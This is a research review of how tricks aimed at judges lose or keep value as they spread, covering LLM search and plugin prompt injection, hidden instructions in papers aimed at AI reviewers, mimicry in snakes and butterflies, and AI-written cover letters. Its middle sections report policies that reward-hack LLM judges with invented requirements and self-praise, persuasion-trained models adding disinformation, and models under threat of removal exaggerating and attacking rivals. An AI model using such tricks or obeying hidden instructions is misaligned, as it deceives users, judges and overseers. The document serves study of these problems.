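The researchers then gave Bing Copilot and Perplexity, another search assistant, four competing listings and varied how many of them attacked. An honest listing did better if it started attacking, no matter how many rivals already were. But all the listings were recommended less often when all of them attacked than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, the model behind Perplexity in this test, often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks. The competitors face a prisoner's dilemma even if attacks are free, because when they all attack, they lose recommendations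 that no one in the group gains.

A similar pattern appeared when models chose between plugins, external tools that supply information such as news. Claude 3 Opus preferred a neutral plugin that gathered news from many sources, but a plugin for a single source could override this preference with an attack. When several plugins attacked, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral plugin, so the single-source plugins always stood to gain by attacking, but it selected them less often overall when several attacked.

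The models were from 2024, and the search requests named the researchers' own website, which real users would rarely do. The result may therefore be weak evidence of how easily current assistants can be manipulated. But the same incentive could arise with any judge that rejects all the competitors when their tricks conflict.

Real competitors choose repeatedly whether to attack, so each might hold back until a rival attacks, and attack in every round after that. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models the contest this way and finds that capping the success rate of attacks barely reduces the incentive to attack.

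An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that attacking a restrained rival brings a one-time gain of 20, and that each competitor then loses 10 per round because both are attacking. Halving the success rate cuts the gain to 10 and the later loss to 5. This halves both the temptation to attack and the punishment that deters it, so the ratio between them stays the same. Subtracting 5 from the attacker's payoff for each attack would work better, because it lowers the temptation to 15 and raises the later loss to 15 per round. The paper itself suggests making manipulation increasingly expensive and rewarding competitors that cooperate over the long term.

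### A claim that stops impressing the judge

In another experiment, the judge's preference for a trick did change as more competitors used it. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one of ten skincare products. One came from a well-known brand and the other nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating and ingredients. Some of the invented brands added a made-up claim that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a clinical trial had proved it effective. The well-known brand never made this claim.

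| Invented brands making the claim | Recommendations for the well-known brand | For each brand making the claim | For invented brands without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none made it | 0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% | 0% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% | all made it |

Part of the decline comes from splitting recommendations among more brands. If the brands making the claim had kept their combined 80.2% of recommendations, nine of them would have had 8.9% each. They had only 0.7%, because the models went back to recommending the well-known brand. The models had not been retrained, but they were given all ten descriptions at once, and a claim made for nine products no longer distinguished any of them. So comparison can create real negative frequency dependence even when the judge learns nothing.

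It's unclear how general this is. The invented brands all used the same stock claim, while real competitors would probably vary theirs. The models could also choose a familiar brand instead. In a contest among ten unknown brands that all made the claim, one of them would have to win. Gemini was also less deterred by the repeated claim than the other models were. When all nine brands made it, Gemini still chose one of them 15% of the time, compared with 0.6% for Claude.

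Chu and Hou describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Making the claim was always worthwhile, since invented brands without it won none of the 1,414 trials in which they faced at least one rival with it. But they had also won nothing when no brand made the claim, so their rivals' claims took nothing from them. Nine brands that all make the claim do slightly better than nine that all refrain (0.7% against zero), so this is not a true dilemma for the invented brands unless the claim has some downside. The early adopter took its 80% from the well-known brand, which got most of it back without using the trick.

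The same paper gives some evidence on escalation. In contests between the well-known brand and one invented brand, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand 69% of the time when that brand made the standard claim and 93% when it made a bolder one that mentioned a famous laboratory and an award. The bolder claim lowered Claude's rate from 55% to 9%. Competitors would therefore have had a reason to exaggerate further when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but not when Claude was.

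### Training a policy on comparisons

Developers can also use comparisons as the reward in training. Two research groups tried this, and it did not prevent reward hacking in either case, even though seeing a good answer next to a bad one might be expected to make a judge harder to fool.

Liu and colleagues, whose runs with separately scored responses produced the invented refusals described earlier, repeated the experiment with judges that compared two responses at a time. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, the judge compared all 28 pairs, and each response's reward was the fraction of the other seven that it beat. Training took roughly six times as long as with separate scores, so the researchers used only one starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B.

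The outcome again depended on whether the judge had learned to reason like the gold judge. The policy trained with a non-reasoning judge did badly under the gold judge, even though the two judges had agreed on 90% of ordinary pairs. The policy trained with a reasoning judge, which had agreed with the gold judge on 95%, kept improving under the gold judge. On Arena-Hard-V2, it scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The policy from the separate scoring runs had scored 39.1% on the hard prompts. The new policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, nearly matched OpenAI's o3 on those prompts.

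The policy used fake endings and self-praise like those in the earlier runs, but it also added invented requirements to the user's request. Its own answer met these requirements, while the rival answer, written without them, did not. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge, tended to treat the requirements as real. This kind of trick lowers the rival's standing as well as raising the policy's own, which is impossible when the judge scores each answer separately.

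When every response uses a trick, separate scores may tie and leave nothing to learn, but a judge that must choose a winner from each pair still produces winners and losers. Suppose all eight responses use the trick, four of them in a slightly stronger form that beats the weaker form 55% of the time. The win-rate formula, adjusted for a group of eight, gives the stronger form an average reward about 0.06 higher. The judge's random choices give the rewards a standard deviation of roughly 0.2, so the stronger form's average advantage is about 0.3 higher. That is enough for training to reinforce the stronger form gradually, and the process can repeat with a still stronger one.

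The training reward would not reveal any of this. Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half, whether the policy is improving, getting worse or learning to cheat. Liu and colleagues had to track progress by comparing the policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

Kenton and colleagues tested comparison as an alternative to debate training. The judge saw two solutions to the same mathematics problem and chose the one it considered better, which received a reward of 1 while the other received 0. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge less likely to accept a wrong one. Instead, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time.

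Their explanation is that comparison trains a policy more efficiently towards whatever the judge prefers, and the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. If a policy solves 70% of problems and its two attempts are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so something other than correctness must decide the winner in 58% of comparisons. The real figure is probably higher, since two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, depending on how hard it is. A judge that assessed two correct solutions separately could approve both, and the policy would then learn nothing from their differences in style.

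The researchers compared this preliminary test with a matching single-solution run but did not examine the policy's answers in detail, so it isn't known which tricks the policy learned.

### Learning to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete at writing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates, or social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who read two messages about the same subject and chose the one they preferred.

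The researchers trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. During training, both competing messages came from the same model, so no model trained against a separate rival that was also learning. The model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience chose. In a second method, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. After training, the models competed against their untrained versions on new subjects, and GPT-4o checked each message against the source material for false or misleading content.

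The table shows the results for text feedback. El and Zou counted misrepresentation of the product in sales pitches, and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
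| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also increased, from 23% to 25% for Llama and from 27% to 30% for Qwen.

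The paper's headline figures are relative, so some increases sound larger than they are. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table. Two of its three headline comparisons combine a gain from one run with a rise in deception from another. In sales, for instance, a 6.3-point gain from one training method is paired with a 14% rise in deception from the other.

Deception was probably not the main reason for the wins. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained Llama's sales pitches. Even if all of those pitches would have lost without their false claims, they would account for less than half of the 5.9-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as a more persuasive style, or from exaggerations that GPT-4o didn't flag. On social media, Llama won more often while its disinformation fell. The link between winning and deception also depended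 on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar characteristics instead of life stories, the models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populism still rose. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

The gains in persuasiveness seem to carry over to people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated audience.

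El and Zou also had models trained with the two methods compete against each other, which gives a rough idea of what happens when both rivals train. When Llama wrote the election statements, an untrained model won 45% of contests against one trained with text feedback. When both rivals had trained, the split was 52% to 48%. A candidate would therefore have a reason to use a trained model, but once both did, neither would have much of an advantage. Voters would be worse off, because 6.4% of each model's statements would contain disinformation, compared with 5.1% before training.

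### More competitors, and separate learners

The number of competitors could matter as well as the share that use a trick. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) put leading language models into group discussions and told them that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. The researchers used prompts and did not train the models. Another model rated how much the participants exaggerated their own contributions, attacked each other, used inflammatory language or flattered others. The table gives the combined scores, where higher means more of this behaviour.

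| Task | Ordinary discussion, 4 models | Contest, 4 models | Contest, 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.89 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.92 |

The threat of elimination had a large effect, especially on tasks with no correct answer, where the participants had more room to compete through style. The threat also lowered the factual accuracy score of the essays from 0.50 to 0.26. Raising the number of participants from four to ten made no significant difference, according to Ma and colleagues. The scores were somewhat lower in the larger group, possibly because some of the six added models were milder.

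The study shows that the judge's feedback affects which tactics appear. When a neutral judge commented on the quality of each proposal after every round, the score for persuasive essays with four models fell from 1.18 to 0.71. A judge that openly favoured certain participants made flattery more common. Every participant got the same warning, so the study did not vary the share of competitors under pressure.

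In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who used the trick, or a single policy supplied both sides of the contest. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026) comes closer to a market of separate developers. It simulates a user's agent choosing among websites, whose own agents repeatedly adapt their profiles to attract it. The adapting websites gained 48.6% more exposure, while the quality of the user agent's choices was 1.25 points lower than when profiles stayed the same.

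These figures show that competitors can benefit from adapting while the judge's choices get worse, but they don't show how much a trick helps as more policies use it. To measure that, researchers would need to train, say, ten separate policies against one judge and allow one, five or nine of them to learn a known trick. In each case, they would record the win rates of the policies with and without the trick, and how much one policy without it would gain by adopting it. Repeating the experiment with a judge that scores answers separately would show how much of any decline in the trick's benefit comes from comparing answers with each other.

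## Field observations in animals, hiring and public evaluation

Tricks in the wild, in hiring and in academic publishing spread without researchers assigning them, and the receivers have something to lose if they are fooled. These cases show how real receivers respond, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because other conditions change at the same time and nobody can rerun the same population without the trick.

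### Sea snakes in New Caledonia

Shine and colleagues caught turtle-headed sea snakes every January from 2004 to 2021 in two shallow bays at Noumea. The species is practically harmless. About 80% of the snakes are black, about 10% have bright black-and-white bands, and the rest have grey bands that darken with age. The banded forms resemble highly venomous sea snakes that live in the same bays. The researchers microchipped and released each snake, and made 2,673 captures of 1,427 individuals.

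A form's share at a site tended to fall by the next survey when the form was unusually common and to rise when it was unusually rare. The relationship was strong for all three forms (p < 0.0001 for each). The three tests are not independent, since a rise in one form's share lowers the others', but an analysis of raw counts gave a similar result. A year with many banded snakes predicted a drop in their number and no change in the number of black snakes.

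Some of this pattern would appear without any natural selection. Suppose exactly 10% of the snakes are always banded, and a survey catches 60 snakes, which is about the average for one site in one year. By chance, the survey will often find around 14% or 6%. The best guess for the next survey is still 10%, so a high figure will usually be followed by a fall and a low one by a rise. The researchers caught about half of the resident snakes in a typical survey, which reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it.

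Mimicry is also hard to establish as the cause. The three forms survived equally well after their first capture, so any protection from bands must mostly benefit very young snakes. Shine and colleagues consider this plausible because population changes depend mainly on how many young survive, and more survive after windy winters, when predators hunt less. But the black form, which mimics nothing, also declined after years when it was common. Predators that learn to look for whichever form they meet most often could produce this pattern in all three forms.

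The researchers found no sign that the forms differed in habitat or diet, or that colour depended on sex. They point out that small fish guarding their nests attack black snakes and leave banded ones alone. But those fish don't eat the snakes, and the study did not record attacks by the large fish and sea eagles that might eat them. Shine and colleagues call the evidence for mimicry circumstantial and suggest testing it with artificial snakes of different colours.

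### Butterflies in the Ryukyu Islands

The sea snake study did not relate the number of mimics to the number of venomous snakes. Tsurui‐Sato, Sato and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence for frequency‐dependent selection maintaining polymorphism in the Batesian mimic Papilio polytes*, made this comparison for a swallowtail butterfly in southern Japan. Some females of the species look like an unpalatable butterfly, and the others look like the males. The researchers counted both kinds of female and the unpalatable species on five islands between 2014 and 2017, and calculated two figures for each island:

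mimic ratio = mimetic females / all females of the mimicking species

advantage index = unpalatable butterflies / (unpalatable butterflies + mimetic females)

Islands with a higher advantage index had a higher mimic ratio. The correlation between differences in the two figures was about 0.9, whether the researchers controlled for distance between islands, genetic distance or climate. An earlier version of the index also had plain females in the denominator, so they lowered both figures and could produce a positive correlation through arithmetic alone. The new index leaves them out. Both figures still include the number of mimetic females, but extra mimetic females raise the ratio and lower the index, which would tend to produce a negative correlation.

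The main rival explanation was ancestry. If neither form had an advantage, closely related populations should have similar mimic ratios. Mitochondrial DNA from 137 butterflies did not fit this prediction, although such DNA is inherited only from the mother. The small number of islands is a greater weakness. Five islands can be shuffled in only 120 ways, so a test that permutes whole islands can't produce a p-value below about 0.008, but some reported values are below 0.001.

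The result also differs from the simplest version of the theory, because the advantage index and the mimic ratio rose together. If mimics made up the same percentage of animals with the warning pattern on every island, such as the 78% in the earlier example, the advantage index would be 22% everywhere and only the mimic ratio would vary. The difference may arise because the islands have different predators, or because the absolute number of unpalatable butterflies matters, as in the simulation by Honma and colleagues.

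Further evidence comes from Miyako Island, where the mimic ratio rose rapidly between 1975 and 1989, after the unpalatable species became established. Mimicry theory predicts this rise, but there was no comparison island where the unpalatable species had been kept out. Neither the Miyako data nor the survey included how often birds attacked each form. The evidence therefore supports the idea that the unpalatable species limits how common mimics become, but it doesn't show how much protection a mimic loses as mimics become more common.

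### Cover letters on a freelance platform

Researchers can observe the receivers' decisions much more closely in hiring. On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and workers apply with a price and a brief cover letter. On 19 April 2023, the platform introduced a tool that wrote a letter for a specific job with one click. Only workers on certain membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had.

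*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) analysed 5.8 million applications for 114,244 jobs over eight months around the tool's launch. It measured how closely each letter was tailored to the job by comparing the distinctive words in the letter and the job post. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.31 standard deviations. Access to the tool most helped workers who had previously sent generic letters, so it narrowed the differences between workers.

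Before the launch, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored had about a 0.49-percentage-point higher chance of a callback, meaning a private conversation started by the employer. The average callback rate was about 7%. After the launch, the difference fell by 52% to about 0.24 points, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

Tailoring a letter therefore still helped a worker get a callback, but only about half as much as before. The benefit shrank even though the tool wrote only about 17% of the letters sent after its launch. The total share of AI-written letters was probably higher, since workers could also use ChatGPT.

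Workers who didn't use the tool also lost out. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the others. Employers may have recognized some of the AI-written letters, but they also seem to have trusted tailoring less in general. Cui and colleagues found that the benefit of tailoring was smaller at every level, so the link had not weakened only because more letters now met some minimum standard.

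Employers responded within the first month. The link fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the launch and by 28% among the others. Few employers hire repeatedly there, so most could not have learned from hiring a disappointing worker. They may have noticed that far more letters were polished, or heard about ChatGPT in the news. Unlike the predators in the mimicry models, employers can reason about how applicants produced a signal.

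Employers turned partly to work histories. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews on the platform, became 22% stronger. The link between reputation and job offers did not change significantly. Giving more weight to past work favours established freelancers over newcomers, who may have only a letter to show.

Cui and colleagues could estimate the tool's effect on letters by comparing workers who had access with workers who didn't. They had no such comparison group for the 52% fall, because all employers faced the changed market at once. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 five weeks earlier may also have contributed to the fall. Access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a callback by an estimated 5%, but this result did not hold up when the researchers allowed for modest differences in the two groups' underlying trends.

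### Who gets hired when letters stop helping

Galdin and Silbert studied the same platform over a longer period, from January 2021 to July 2024. Their sample had 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs. They had a language model grade letters on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had understood the task, instead of counting shared words.

Before ChatGPT, improving a letter's score by one standard deviation raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. From late March 2024, the same improvement was worth a price cut of only $15. Employers began giving less weight to good letters soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and gave them even less after the platform introduced its own tool.

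Galdin and Silbert also checked whether the letters had ever been informative. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored letters, and hired workers with better-tailored letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, the letter's score no longer predicted the rating. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted it, but employers can't see that time. Among letters written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower.

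The letters' scores varied more than before, so the letters had not all become alike. But the differences between them no longer predicted which workers would do a good job.

To estimate what this does to hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and removed letters as a signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, and the number of jobs filled fell by 1.5%. Able workers tended to charge more, so they were hurt when employers gave more weight to price. Employers were slightly better off, because lower wages more than made up for getting less able workers.

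These are simulated effects of losing the signal completely, not measured changes in who got hired. Cui and colleagues studied months in which the signal had lost only part of its value, and they found no change in hiring rates or the average winning price. Those figures don't measure workers' ability, so employers could have filled as many jobs at the same prices with less able workers.

The two papers also differ on how well employers can replace the signal. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers partly made up for the loss by turning to work histories. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, so an employer who relied on them would still find it very hard to identify the best applicants.

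The tool made tailored letters less informative even when nobody lied, because a good letter no longer showed that the worker had spent time on it. Unlike a mimic, a freelancer who uses the tool may be excellent at the job, and everything in the letter may be true.

Better detection would therefore help employers less than it helps predators. A bird that learned to tell mimics from unpalatable butterflies could safely eat all the mimics, but an employer who could identify every AI-written letter would still not know which senders were able, because able and less able workers both use the tool.

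### Leaderboards that correct for length and style

Public leaderboards rank language models by having a judge compare their answers, and the judges often prefer longer ones. Two leaderboards responded in 2024 by changing how they calculated the rankings. AlpacaEval, where a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent, introduced a length-controlled win rate. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous answers, added an option called style control, which adjusts for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text.

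Both methods use regression to estimate how much a feature affects the verdict, then predict the result with the difference in that feature removed. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, and the regression indicates that its extra length alone would give an otherwise equal model 55%. A 60% win rate is odds of 1.5 to 1, and 55% is about 1.22 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.23 to 1, or a corrected win rate of about 55%.

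AlpacaEval's length correction reduces the gain from padding answers, however many developers pad them. Employers on Freelancer.com gave all tailored letters less credit, whereas a leaderboard can keep the judge's verdicts and subtract only the estimated effect of length. AlpacaEval's maintainers reported that the correction also raised the correlation between its rankings and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

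A regression doesn't separate padding from useful detail, though, so if longer answers are better partly because they are more complete, the correction also removes some deserved credit. It covers only the features someone has chosen to measure, so a developer can still gain from flattery or a confident tone. And because developers rarely disclose why their models write long answers, the corrections give little evidence of how many deliberately exploited the bias or how the benefit changed as more did.

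### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers, in white or microscopic type, asking AI reviewers for a favourable review. People don't notice the text, but a language model reads it if a reviewer uploads the paper.

The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces the idea of hiding instructions to AI reviewers in papers to a social media post in November 2024 and a research paper from 2 December 2024. Both were meant to expose the weakness. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) reports finding 18 papers with hidden instructions on the preprint server arXiv by 7 July 2025. Seven used identical wording, which suggests that authors were copying a template. The same searches found none on four other preprint servers.

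The count is a lower bound because authors can hide instructions in a confidential conference submission and delete them before posting the paper publicly. The searches caught only authors who left the instructions in. Without knowing what share of submissions used the trick at several points in time, nobody can tell how its benefit changed as it spread.

The benefit depends first on whether reviewers use AI. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024 were AI-assisted. If each paper gets four reviews and each review independently has a 15.8% chance of being AI-assisted, about half of papers get at least one AI-assisted review. The trick works only if that reviewer gave the model the full paper and the model followed the instructions in it. Lin cites an experiment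 in which such instructions raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own test they had no effect when the user asked for critical comments.

AI reviewers usually read each paper separately, so the trick's effect on scores need not weaken as more authors use it. Conferences have instead made the trick riskier to use. On 11 July 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) added a statement to its *Publication Ethics* declaring the practice scientific misconduct, even though its reviewers were not allowed to use AI to write reviews. The organizers had found "a handful of cases" among the accepted papers. They reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee but let the papers stand because the conference was about to start. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, violations can now lead to rejection without review, and organizers may share violators'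 names with other conferences and journals.

For its 2026 conference, ICML used the same technique against reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers hid an instruction in every submitted paper for language models to include two phrases in their reviews. The organizers chose the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a review containing both had almost certainly come from a model. They acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and a person checked every case.

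The organizers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. Many of these reviewers had papers of their own at the conference, and the organizers rejected 497 submissions linked to 398 of them. The organizers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. But the method misses many violations, because a reviewer can remove the phrases or reword the text. Agarwal and colleagues expected to catch only the most careless users, so the 1% is another lower bound.

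The large neuroscience and AI conference NeurIPS adopted similar traps in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* describes a reviewer who discovered the hidden text and at first rejected the paper, believing its authors had put it there. He withdrew the complaint after finding similar text in a second paper. The traps had given honest papers a feature that reviewers had learned to treat as a sign of cheating, so the organizers had to tell reviewers not to penalize those papers.

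Traps of this kind at least test for a specific action. General detectors of AI-written text are less reliable because their results depend heavily on how they divide up a document. Wang and colleagues report that one method gave 28.2% of 969 submissions to a NeurIPS track the maximum AI score, while another flagged 12.7% with high confidence. After several analyses, NeurIPS decided to reject 178 of the submissions and request evidence of substantial human work for another 123.

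Conferences still had no common policy on AI reviewing in 2026. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, prohibited reviewers from using language models and treated hidden instructions as misconduct. The AI conference AAAI gave every paper an official AI review, without a score, in addition to its human reviews. An official AI review gives every author a reason to write for the AI reviewer, so such a system needs its own defences.

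Organizers can find hidden text fairly easily by comparing the text in a file with what appears on the page. A stronger trick that uses no hidden text may already be available. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a program repeatedly rewrote papers in response to an AI reviewer's comments, without changing the scientific evidence. It succeeded in 75% of cases and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. The most effective changes were to the discussion of related work and the analysis, which authors also revise for legitimate reasons. Wang and colleagues surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and found little direct evidence of how authors have adapted to the new rules, so it isn't known whether authors are switching to this method.

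### How quickly receivers responded

| Receiver | Time to respond | What it relied on instead |
|---|---|---|
| Predators of sea snakes | Within a year, if predators cause the pattern | Unknown |
| Employers on Freelancer.com | Within a month of the tool's launch | Work histories, mainly for callbacks |
| AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena | About a year after each leaderboard opened | The same verdicts, corrected for length or style |
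| ICML | Days to weeks for a rule, eight months for the first mass penalties | Human reviews, protected by hidden markers |

These times have different starting points, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the employers' speed makes sense because each could trust letters less without consulting anyone or proving that a particular worker had used AI. A leaderboard's operators have to agree on a new formula, but they can apply it to every model without accusing any developer of cheating. ICML had to prove individual violations before it could punish anyone, which required a marker that reviewers would not produce by accident.

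The available alternatives also mattered. Employers already had work histories on the same page as the letters, and leaderboards could estimate a correction from thousands of past comparisons. Conferences had no measure of a new paper's quality that could replace reviews, so they tried to protect the reviews. Employers hiring people for their first job may be in a similar position, since those applicants have no work history.
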